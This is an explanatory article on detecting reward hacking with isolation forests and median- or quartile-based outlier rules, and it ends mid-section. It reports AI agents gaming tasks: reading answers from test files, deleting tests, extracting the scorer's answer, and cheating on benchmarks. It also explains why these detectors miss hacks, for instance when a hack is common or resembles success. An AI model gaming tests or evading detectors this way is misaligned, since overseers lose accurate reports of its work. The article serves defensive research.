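# Detecting reward hacking with statistical anomaly detectors: isolation forests, robust outlier thresholds and their limits

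## Reward hacking and the search for unusual episodes

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high measured reward without achieving what the designers of the reward wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score used in training is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, such as a finished race or a working program. An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete attempt at the task, with its actions, observations and rewards. People can look for reward hacks by reading episodes one at a time, but it takes less work to use a statistical method that summarises each episode in a few numbers and flags the episodes whose numbers are unusual. The usual tools are isolation forests, which score a point by how few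 random splits separate it from the rest, and cut-offs based on quartiles or the median.

The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. In DeepMind's (2020) terms, the points for targets were a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn, but they changed which behaviour was optimal. Training worked as it should, since circling earned more points than racing.

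Coding tasks can be exploited in the same way. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding agent gets a problem statement, a file of test cases and a script that runs its solution on them. The agent can submit a program that looks up the expected answers in the file and prints them, passing every test without solving the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other tricks from tasks built on public code repositories, including deleting the tests and exiting early with a success status.

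Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Write P(a) for the average proxy reward that policy a earns, and T(a) for its average reward under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies a and b with P(a) < P(b) but T(a) > T(b), so that switching from a to b raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random,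 every proxy is hackable unless one of the two reward functions is constant.

That standard is very demanding, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces it with a looser one. It counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Both definitions concern averages over a whole policy. A detector that scores episodes has to determine whether a particular attempt earned its reward in the intended way, and somebody has to judge what was intended.

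### Why look without labels

With a large collection of episodes labelled "hack" or "honest", people could train an ordinary classifier, but it would learn the hacks that someone has already found, and new ones keep turning up. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces one progression. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. A labelled collection from the start of the year probably couldn't have covered the July attack.

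The change can also be abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. They proposed anomaly detection in response, since a monitor that needs examples of the new behaviour will be ready too late.

Another option is to measure the true objective directly and compare it with the proxy, but this is often impossible. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that training uses proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the objective includes arrival time, comfort, obedience to traffic law and more, and someone would have to weigh each against the others. Code is easier to check because designers can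 hold back some tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that every model they tried could pass the visible tests on every task, but results on held-out tests were worse, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. Where such a check exists, it is better evidence of reward hacking than any measure of how unusual an episode is.

The remaining option is to read the episodes, which is slow. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 simulated environments. Experts labelled 2,156 of them, about one in seven, because annotating the rest was too expensive. Readers also sometimes disagree. A later version of the study, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), reports agreement by category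 using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.902 for direct interference with the reward signal. It was 0.756 for episodes in which the agent seemed to drift from the intended behaviour, because annotators had to distinguish a misaligned agent from one that was merely performing poorly.

### From an episode to a flag

A detector of the kind at issue here works in five steps. Software records an episode. It then reduces the record to a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers. One of the detectors that Shihab and colleagues built uses ten numbers per episode, computed from the rewards. They name eight:

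- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the rewards, which describe the level, the spread, the lopsidedness and the weight of the extremes;
- the autocorrelation (how far the series resembles a delayed copy of itself) and the trend;
- the largest jump in reward, and the number of jumps beyond three standard deviations.

None of these features records whether the boat finished the race, so the detector has to infer the hack from patterns in the rewards, and it can only use patterns that its features capture. Suppose the circling boat hits one target per second for three seconds and then takes three seconds to come round again, so that its rewards repeat the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The autocorrelation between this series and itself one second later is about 0.33, which a boat racing normally past clusters of targets might well produce too. At six seconds, the autocorrelation is 1.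 A detector with only the one-second feature would miss most of the regularity that distinguishes circling from normal racing.

In the third step, the detector gives the vector an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the episode is compared with a reference set, the episodes the detector learned from. Shihab and colleagues use an isolation forest for this. The fourth step flags the episode if its score is above a cut-off, which they set at the 90th percentile of scores in the training data. Neither the scoring nor the cut-off uses the true objective.

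The last step is a person. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests AI models, shows how much rests on it. METR was running OpenAI's model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and its staff picked out the runs with anomalously high scores and inspected them by hand. They describe the false positive rate of this filter as very high, and they use it only to decide what to read. In three families of tasks the reading turned up real hacks. The staff then read every run in those families and found far more, because many attempts at hacking had failed and so had never produced a high score. (METR uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task, successful or not, and its tests pay the model no actual reward. The model's behaviour there is evidence of what training taught it.)

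### Measuring a detector on 100 episodes

To find out how good a detector is, someone has to label a sample after all. Here is an invented sample of 100 episodes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Honest episodes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of episodes that are hacks, here 10 in 100, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are hacks, here 6 of 15, or 40 percent. The higher it is, the less time the reviewer wastes on honest episodes. Recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 percent. People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, which in the table is 60 percent. The two can differ widely because honest episodes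 are so numerous. For the same reason, precision falls when hacks become rarer, even if the detector doesn't change.

Plain accuracy is of little use here because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 90 of the 100 episodes correctly, while this detector classifies 87 correctly.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the cut-off, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest episode. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every hack above every honest episode gets 1. AUC is short for "area under the curve", and the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table alone. There are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a hack and an honest episode. In 6 × 81 = 486 of them, the hack is above the cut-off and the honest episode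 is below it, so the hack scores higher. In 4 × 9 = 36, the reverse is true. The order within the other 378 pairs is unknown, so the AUC could be anything from 0.54 to 0.96. Precision and recall at one cut-off are therefore not enough to judge how well a detector ranks hacks above honest episodes.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure in practice, because it requires a count of the hacks that nobody noticed. METR once ran two filters over the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the rule that picks out high scores, and a second language model that read the transcripts. Both filters caught the same two hacks. The second model also caught two that the rule missed, and the rule caught one that the second model missed. The rule therefore found three of the five known hacks, or 60 percent. Its true recall may well be lower, since the five don't include any hacks that both filters missed.

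### Unusual and wrong

The method assumes that hacks are rare and that they look different from other episodes. Rarity matters most in the reference set. If most of the reference episodes show boats circling in the lagoon, a boat that races will be the outlier. The frequency of hacks varies widely. METR found them in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in every run it generated on one RE-Bench task. A reference set of episodes known to be honest would remove this worry, but somebody would have to check them, which would bring back the labeling that the method was supposed to avoid.

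Episodes "look different" only if their features differ, so two episodes with the same feature vector get the same anomaly score, whatever the agent did in them. Even a perfect measure of unusualness would leave episodes in all four cells of the table above, because being unusual and being a hack are separate properties.

Anomaly detection works best on hacks that are also unusual. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, and compared the result with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the running program for the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on. The code appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which any rule that flags extreme scores should catch. Ordinary honest episodes, such as one that produces a correct kernel of middling speed, are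 also easy to classify.

A hack can also look like ordinary success. Many HCAST tasks have only two possible scores, and no score exceeds 1, so a cheat and an honest solution both get 1. METR could not use its high-score rule on these tasks. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Hacks are even harder to detect in the repository tasks in *Coding or Cheating?*. The designers of such tasks usually copy a project's full repository and reset it to a date before some bug was fixed, and an agent may try to recover the real fix from what the copy still contains. If it succeeds, the patch is correct and will also pass held-out tests. Only the agent's actions differ from honest work, so a detector that computes its features from rewards cannot distinguish the two.

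Legitimate solutions can also be outliers. A kernel that is ten times faster because it uses a better algorithm will stand out just as a cheat does, and a reviewer who discards it loses the best result in the batch. Sometimes it is disputable whether an outlier is a hack at all. Skalse and colleagues mention HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for which stronger optimisation produced a cartwheel that beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel is a hack if the designers wanted a running gait or if the speed came from a fault in the simulated physics, but it may be a discovery if they wanted speed by any means. The anomaly score is the same in either case. METR found that even where a program can check the result, telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specific knowledge of the field.

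## How an isolation forest scores an episode

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It usually takes only a few random cuts to isolate a feature vector far from the rest, but many to isolate one that is close to others. In an illustration from the 2008 paper, reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Bucharest, a normal point takes 12 cuts to isolate and an anomaly takes 4.

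### Building the trees

A forest consists of many trees, and a program builds each one as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample from the reference set.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a split value at random, anywhere between the smallest and the largest value of that feature in the group. Episodes below the split go left and the others go right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side, until an episode is alone, all the episodes left in a group have the same values, or the tree reaches a depth limit.

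Liu, Ting and Zhou found that 100 trees with 256 episodes per tree worked best, according to Monemizadeh and Kiani's *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest* (2025). Each tree's depth is limited to the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, which is 8 for 256 episodes. The limit saves time, since detecting anomalies doesn't require separating normal episodes from each other.

To score an episode, the program sends its feature vector down every tree and counts the splits on the way. If the path ends in a group that still holds m reference episodes, the program adds an estimate of the splits it would have taken to finish the job. The estimate is c(m), where

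c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

and H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. Computer scientists know c(n) as the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a structure that stores n values by repeated splitting. The total is the path length h, and its average over all the trees is E[h]. The anomaly score is

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)),

where n is the size of the subsample. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12 and c(n) is about 10.2. An episode with a mean path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76, and one with a mean path of 10.2 scores 0.5. MathWorks, whose software includes an isolation forest, advises users to read a score close to 1 as an anomaly and a score below 0.5 as normal.

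The score isn't a probability, so 0.76 doesn't mean a 76 percent chance of a hack. Scores also don't cover the whole range from 0 to 1. With a depth limit of 8, no path can be longer than about 18, so no score can fall below about 0.29. Users usually set the cut-off for flagging an episode by choosing a contamination rate.

### An episode with one jump

This worked example is modeled on the detector from Akter and colleagues, which feeds reward statistics to an isolation forest. In an invented 20-step task, an ordinary episode earns rewards of 0, 0, 2, 2 in a repeating cycle. In a second episode, the agent finds a fault in the scoring and gets 22 instead of 2 at step 11. The table gives the eight features for both episodes. The autocorrelation uses a delay of one step, the trend is the slope of a fitted line, and the count of jumps uses the episode's own standard deviation. The fourth column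 gives an assumed range for the other 255 episodes in the subsample, and the last column is derived from that range.

| Feature | Ordinary episode | Episode with the jump | Range of the other 255 | Chance that one split isolates the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 67% |
| Variance | 1 | 22 | 0.5 to 2 | 93% |
| Skewness | 0 | 3.8 | −1 to 1 | 59% |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 16.5 | 1 to 4 | 81% |
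| Autocorrelation | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0% |
| Trend | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0% |
| Largest change | 2 | 22 | 2 to 4 | 90% |
| Number of jumps | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

If the tree picks the largest change, the split value can fall anywhere between 2 and 22, and any value above 4 isolates the hack, which happens 18 times in 20. If the tree picks the autocorrelation, the split can't isolate the hack, because its value lies in the middle of the other episodes' values. Since the tree picks each feature equally often, the first split isolates the hack with a probability of about 61 percent. A split that fails to isolate it can only narrow the ranges of the remaining episodes, so the next split has at least the same chance. The mean path length is therefore at most 1/0.61, or about 1.6, and the score is about 0.9.

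That calculation applies only to trees whose subsample includes the hack. If it is the only hack among 10,000 reference episodes, it will be in fewer than 3 trees out of 100 on average.

### Exact path lengths for one feature

A formula shows what happens in the other 97 trees. In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the exact mean path for a single feature when the trees have no depth limit. If the values in order are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the mean path of xᵢ is a sum with one term for each gap between neighbouring values. Each term is the gap's width divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far edge. A gap next to xᵢ therefore adds exactly 1, and a narrow gap far away adds almost nothing.

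Suppose the feature is the largest change in reward, and the subsample holds four honest episodes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a hack at 22. The hack's mean path is 1/21 + 1/20 + 1/19 + 1, or 1.15, which is much shorter than the honest episodes' mean paths of between 2.69 and 3.45.

When the trees are built from the four honest episodes alone, all the splits lie between 1 and 4. The hack, scored afterwards, therefore always ends up in the same group as the honest episode at 4, and both get a mean path of 1.83. A change of 22,000 would also get 1.83, because the trees don't measure how far a new episode lies outside the range they were built on. With 256 evenly spaced honest values, the outermost episode has a mean path of H(255) and a score of 0.66, which is also the highest score any later hack can get from this feature. Clearing the reference set of hacks therefore has a drawback, since the forest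 gives its highest scores to extreme episodes that were in the data used to build it.

The same arithmetic gives an honest episode in the middle of the 256 a score of only 0.48. But some honest episode is always farthest out, and the forest will always rank it near the top. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they drew sets of 20 points from a uniform distribution, in which no point is anomalous by design. The points with the shortest paths were mostly at the ends, and some were not far from their neighbours. Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points in a sample, whether they come from record-breaking honest episodes or from reward hacking.

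### Masking, swamping and repeated hacks

Masking occurs when anomalies hide one another. For example, the small subsample might contain three hacks, at 20, 21 and 22, along with the honest episodes at 1, 2, 3 and 4. A split in the wide gap between the two groups no longer isolates any hack. The hack at 21 has a hack on either side, and its mean path rises to 3.10. The honest episode at 1 has a mean path of 2.77, so it looks more anomalous than the hack at 21.

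Swamping is the opposite error, in which a detector flags normal points because they lie near anomalies. In this example, the honest episodes are again at 1 to 4 and a hack is at 22, but there is also an honest episode at 20, perhaps from an agent that found a much better method. Adding that episode raises the hack's mean path length from 1.15 to 2.04. The added episode's mean path length is 2.17, and the next shortest is 2.77, so any cut-off that catches the hack with a reasonable margin also flags the honest episode at 20.

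Masking gets worse as a hack spreads, because agents that discover an exploit tend to repeat it. Suppose every use of the exploit produces the same feature vector. No split can separate identical vectors, so the tree leaves them together and adds c(m) for the m copies. If it takes 1.6 splits to cut off the whole group, as in the worked example, the score depends on the share of the subsample that the group makes up:

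| Copies of the hack among 256 episodes | Share | Mean path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 5% | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 25% | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 50% | 10.5 | 0.49 |

When the hack makes up 5 percent of the data, it already scores about the same as the outermost of 256 evenly spaced honest values, and at 50 percent its score no longer distinguishes it from them. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for hacks that are close together but not identical. For a cluster of anomalies at the edge of the data, the gap the forest needs to catch them all grows with the square of their number.

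Growing each tree from a small random subsample raises the scores of repeated hacks. In a reference set of 10,000 episodes with 500 identical hacks, trees grown from the full set would give the hacks a score of about 0.59. A subsample of 256 episodes contains about 13 hacks on average, and trees grown from subsamples of that size give them a score of about 0.67. The improvement is modest because subsampling leaves the proportion of hacks roughly unchanged. It helps more when hacks are rare. With 50 hacks among the 10,000 episodes, a typical subsample contains only one or two, so there are few duplicates to lower their score.

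Masking can also begin when the features are computed, before the forest is applied. If the agent in the 20-step episode exploits the fault three times, collecting 22 each time, the standard deviation of the rewards rises to 7.6. A change must then exceed three times that, or 22.8, to count as a jump. The largest change is only 22, so the number of jumps drops from 2 to 0. The episode with more exploitation therefore looks normal on that feature, although its variance of 58 still marks it as unusual.

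### Hacks between two groups

One split can isolate an anomaly at the edge of the data, but an anomaly between two groups needs at least two splits, one on each side. This matters for tasks where honest agents receive very little reward when they fail and nearly all of it when they succeed, while an exploit yields a reward somewhere in between.

Suppose 100 failures have total rewards of 1 to 100, one point apart, and 100 successes have rewards of 118 to 217, also one point apart. One hack earns 109, nine points from its nearest neighbour on either side. By the formula of Zheng and colleagues, the hack has a mean path of 6.9, while the honest failure with a reward of 1, at the outer edge of its group, has a mean path of 5.9. The forest therefore ranks the honest failure as more anomalous than the hack. With only three episodes in each group and the same gaps, the hack would have the shortest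 path. Each honest episode added on either side makes the hack's path slightly longer.

In general, Zheng and colleagues found that the gap needed to catch a lone anomaly in the middle grows with the square root of the number of normal points and with the unevenness of their spacing. For a lone anomaly at the edge, the gap needed depends only on the spacing.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with a simpler detector, which scores a point by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. With k = 5, the hack at 109 would score 9.8 and no honest episode would score more than 3, so that detector would find the hack at once. But someone has to choose k, and if an exploit has occurred more than k times, each copy has at least k others close by and looks normal. The isolation forest doesn't need this choice, and they conclude that it adapts better to different kinds of anomaly but is slower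 to flag them.

### False low-score regions

Every split in a standard forest tests one feature, so on a plot of two features every cut runs parallel to an axis. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) showed in *Extended Isolation Forest* that this distorts the scores. They used a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0), for which a sensible detector would give equal scores at equal distances from the centre. The standard forest gave lower scores in bands along the two axes. Many horizontal cuts pass through the dense middle of the cloud and continue into the empty space on either side. A point at (4, 0) lies among these cuts, so it takes many to isolate, while a point at (3, 3), about as far from the centre, takes few.

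With two clouds, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands intersect at (0, 0) and (10, 10). No data lie there, but the forest gives these places scores so low that they look like clusters. Hariri and colleagues call them ghost clusters. A reward hack could fall in one. For example, honest agents might use either a steady strategy, with a high mean reward and small changes, or an erratic one, with a low mean and large changes. A hack with a high mean and large changes would then fall in a ghost cluster, because each value is common among honest episodes and only the combination is unusual.

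The extended isolation forest cuts at random angles. For each split it draws a random direction n (a vector with one component per feature) and a random point p within the range of the data. An episode x goes left if (x − p)·n ≤ 0 and right otherwise. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Hariri and colleagues trained both versions on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. The extended version raised the AUC from 0.869 to 0.999 for the two clouds and from 0.809 to 0.924 for points along a wave-shaped curve.

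Angled cuts make the forest sensitive to the scale of each feature. A standard forest gives the same result whether a feature runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000, because it picks each split value uniformly from the feature's range. An angled cut adds the features together, so the feature with the widest range dominates the sum. In the worked example, the variance spans more than 20 units and the autocorrelation spans 0.6, so a user would have to rescale them first. Hariri and colleagues suggest using fewer features in each cut when the ranges differ greatly.

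Monemizadeh and Kiani report another fault in the extended forest, which can produce its own ghost cluster between two real ones. They placed clouds of points around (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) and three anomalies near the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The standard forest found all three anomalies and the extended forest found two. The geometry may explain the difference. The two coordinates add up to 1 at the centre of each cloud and at the midpoint, so a cut based on their sum cannot separate the three places, and cuts at similar angles do little better. A vertical or horizontal cut can always fall in the wide gap between the midpoint and either cloud.

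This seems to contradict Hariri and colleagues, who considered it a success that the extended forest gave higher scores between two clouds than inside them. Both observations can be true if the scores between the clouds are higher but still below the cut-off. The new evidence is also thin, since the difference is a single point. To fix the problem, Monemizadeh and Kiani rotate the data by a random amount before growing each tree and then use ordinary splits. Hariri and colleagues had tried this in two dimensions with good results, but thought it cumbersome for larger data.

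### What the features leave out

The forest picks every feature equally often, including irrelevant ones. Suppose one feature out of eight reveals a hack, and a split on it isolates the hack nine times in ten. A tree then has about a 62 percent chance of isolating the hack within the eight splits it allows. If 99 irrelevant features accompany the useful one, the chance falls to about 7 percent, and in most trees the hack's path looks like any other. Adding features just in case one reveals a hack can therefore make the detector worse.

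Correlated features distort the score in another way. In the worked example, six of the eight features respond to the same sudden jump, so all six help to isolate it. The boat circling in the lagoon might show up only in its autocorrelation, which the forest splits on one time in eight on average. A designer who chooses reward statistics that mostly measure spikes therefore makes the detector much better at finding spikes than loops, perhaps without noticing.

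The forest also has no information about time beyond what the features record. Shuffling the rewards doesn't change their mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis, and the other four features depend only loosely on order. Moving the reward of 22 from step 11 to step 7 changes only one of the eight features, the trend, which goes from 0.05 to −0.08 and stays within the normal range. If 22 points were the legitimate reward for a lap that takes at least ten steps, receiving it at step 7 would prove that something was wrong, but the forest would give both episodes nearly the same score.

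### Results on real data

Monemizadeh and Kiani also ran the standard, extended and rotated forests on 18 public datasets, none of which concerns reward hacking. The standard forest's reported AUC ranged from 0.974 on a dataset called Shuttle to 0.498 on one called Madelon, which is no better than guessing. The averages below come from their values for the individual datasets:

| Datasets | Standard | Extended | Rotated |
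|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with 3 to 38 features | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Nine with 50 to 501 features | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The drop in the second row fits the argument about irrelevant features, but the datasets also differ in their share of anomalies. Half of the points in Madelon count as anomalies, and the share is between 39 and 50 percent in three of the other eight datasets. A method that assumes anomalies are few should not be expected to work on these four. Still, the standard forest scored only 0.58 on the Census dataset, which has 500 features and 6 percent anomalies.

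The comparison between the standard and extended forests is weaker than it looks, because the reported AUC values seem to depend on the cut-off, which a true AUC does not. On the Http dataset, Monemizadeh and Kiani set the standard forest to flag 20 percent of the points and the extended forest to flag 10 percent. If both forests caught every anomaly, averaging the recall and the share of normal points left unflagged would give 0.902 for the standard forest and 0.952 for the extended one, which are exactly the best values they report. The extended forest's advantage on Http may therefore come entirely from flagging fewer points.

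Even at face value, the extended version gained only about 0.01 on average, far less than on the artificial point clouds that Hariri and colleagues designed to expose the problem. Scores differ between datasets by up to 0.48. For a reward-hack detector, the choice of features probably matters much more than the version of the forest.

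## Quartile and median rules for extreme rewards

An isolation forest combines several features, but an episode's return, the sum of its proxy rewards, may be enough to detect a hack that produces an extremely high score. A rule based on return alone needs a typical value, a measure of spread and a threshold for how far from typical a return can be before it is flagged.

The most familiar rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers still commonly used this rule and advises against it, because extreme values strongly affect both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose ten episodes have returns of 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 60, and the 60 is a hack. The mean is 17.6 and the standard deviation is 15.0, so the upper cut-off is about 62.6 and the rule misses the hack. The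 rule can never flag anything in a sample of ten, even a return of 60,000, because no value in a sample that small can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

Rousseeuw's course slides, *Robust Statistics* (2019), give a realistic example of ten annual incomes, nine between about $14,000 and $35,000 and one of about $4 million. On a logarithmic scale, the largest income is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, but 31 units from the median when the units are based on the quartiles.

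A larger sample helps only if hacks are rare. If a share p of the episodes have the same hacked return and the honest returns hardly vary, the hacks lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This distance falls to 3 when p reaches 10 percent. At that share or above, the three-standard-deviation rule misses every hack, however high its return.

### Quartile fences and the median absolute deviation

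A quarter of the values lie below the first quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the third, Q3. The interquartile range (IQR) is Q3 − Q1. A quartile fence flags values above Q3 + k × IQR or below Q1 − k × IQR. The statistician John Tukey used k = 1.5 for ordinary outliers and, according to the textbook chapter *Robust summaries*, k = 3 for values he called "far out". In the example, Q1 is 12 (the median of the lower five returns) and Q3 is 15 (the median of the upper five), so the IQR is 3. With k = 3, the fences are at 3 and 24, and the rule flags the 60. Other common conventions for finding quartiles in small samples put the upper fence between 23 and 31, so they flag it too.

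The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. The median return is 13, and the sorted distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 47, so the MAD is 1.5. A rule that flags anything more than 3 MAD from the median accepts returns between 8.5 and 17.5, so it also flags the return of 60.

Statisticians often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it estimates the standard deviation of normally distributed data. This factor raises the upper cut-off in the example to 19.7. Rousseeuw warns users to check whether their software applies such factors, and the choice considerably affects the number of false alarms.

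### How many hacks a rule can tolerate

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that can make the estimate useless when replaced with arbitrary values. A measure of spread becomes useless when it grows without limit or shrinks to zero. A single bad value can ruin the standard deviation, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. In large samples, the breakdown point is 25 percent for the IQR and 50 percent for the MAD.

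The IQR can remain reliable with more than 25 percent bad values if they are split evenly between the two ends. *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* attributes the 25 percent limit to the worst case, in which all the bad values lie on the same side. Reward hacks come close to that worst case because successful ones raise the proxy reward.

In the next table, hacks with a return of 60 replace the highest honest returns among the ten, one by one. A rule catches the hacks only if its cut-off is below 60.

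| Hacks among ten | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Q3 + 3 IQR | Median + 3 MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 | 24 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 82.2 | 24 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 95.9 | 204 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 105.8 | 204 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 112.4 | 204 | 107 |

The quartile fence fails once three episodes are hacks, because Q3 is then itself a hacked return. The median rule works until half of the episodes are hacks.

Some training runs reach a point where most episodes are hacks, and the median rule can then flag the honest episodes instead. Suppose six of the ten episodes are hacks that return 60, and the four honest ones return 10, 12, 13 and 15. The median is now 60. Six of the ten distances from it are zero, so the MAD is also zero, and the rule flags every return that isn't exactly 60. That means it flags all four honest episodes and none of the hacks. The quartile fence flags nothing, since Q1 is 13, Q3 is 60 and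 the fences are at −128 and 201. A reviewer would see the same empty list after a batch with no hacks.

A better measure of spread wouldn't solve this. Rousseeuw and Croux (1993), in *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation*, proposed Qn, which uses the distances between pairs of values and doesn't need a median. On clean normal data, Qn needs about 45 values to estimate the spread as precisely as the standard deviation does with 37, while the MAD needs about 100. Like the MAD, Qn has a breakdown point of 50 percent, the highest possible for any reasonable measure of spread. But for ten values, Qn is proportional to the fifteenth-smallest of the 45 pairwise distances. If six of the values come from identical hacks, the fifteen distances between them are all zero, so Qn is zero too.

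### False alarms on ordinary data

Robustness is a poor guide to how many honest episodes a rule will flag. The table below assumes that honest returns are normally distributed and that hacks are too rare to move the cut-offs. The last column also assumes that hacked returns have the same spread as honest ones but a mean three standard deviations higher.

| Rule | Cut-off, in standard deviations from the median | Honest episodes flagged | Flags per 10,000 honest episodes | Hacks caught |
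|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MAD, unscaled | 2.02 | 4.3% | 430 | 84% |
| 1.5 IQR | 2.70 | 0.7% | 70 | 62% |
| 3 MAD, scaled | 3.00 | 0.27% | 27 | 50% |
| 3 IQR | 4.72 | 0.0002% | 0.02 | 4% |

The rules in the first and last rows differ about 18,000-fold in false alarms, yet one published detector names both. To find exploits of bugs in an environment, Akter and colleagues keep "performance bounds" at the median plus or minus 3 MAD, without mentioning a scaling factor, and flag scores beyond the 3-IQR fences. The earlier version by Shihab and colleagues uses the same wording. On a literal reading, the fences decide what gets flagged, and the median bounds have no clear purpose. The choice of rule would matter to anyone rebuilding the detector. Their whole collection has 15,247 episodes. If that many honest episodes had normally distributed returns, the median bounds would flag about 656 and the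 fences would most likely flag none. In the ten-episode example, an honest return of 20 would be outside the median bounds but inside the fences.

These rules also flag scores below the lower fence. A successful hack earns a high proxy reward, so a user looking for successful hacks could drop the lower fence, which would halve the false alarms on symmetric data.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) argue in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that a rule for discarding data has to be conservative, but a much looser one will do for flagging data to investigate. By that standard, unscaled 3 MAD might be acceptable for choosing which episodes a person reads, if that person can handle 430 false alarms in 10,000, but it would be a poor basis for automatically cancelling rewards.

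Chance alone can easily produce a reward that looks suspicious. A single draw from a normal distribution is at least three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 times. The probability that at least one draw is that high is 5.3 percent for 40 draws, 12.6 percent for 100 and 74 percent for 1,000. A large training run will therefore almost always contain a "three-sigma" episode, even if every agent behaved honestly.

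Values that aren't flagged can also be wrong. In another of their examples, 19 of 20 measurements lie between 7.36 and 7.92, and one is 17.64. An investigation finds that a wrongly set instrument caused four errors, three of them among the ordinary values. They describe outliers as often "the tip of the iceberg". METR similarly found many more hacks once its staff read every run in the suspicious task families.

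### Sparse and pass/fail rewards

Many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds. If 80 percent of honest episodes return 0, the median, both quartiles, the IQR and the MAD are 0, and both rules flag every success. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* documents a commercial version of the MAD rule with a default threshold of 3 MAD. It warns that the method can be too aggressive, especially when more than half of the data points share a value.

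With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the outcome depends entirely on the pass rate:

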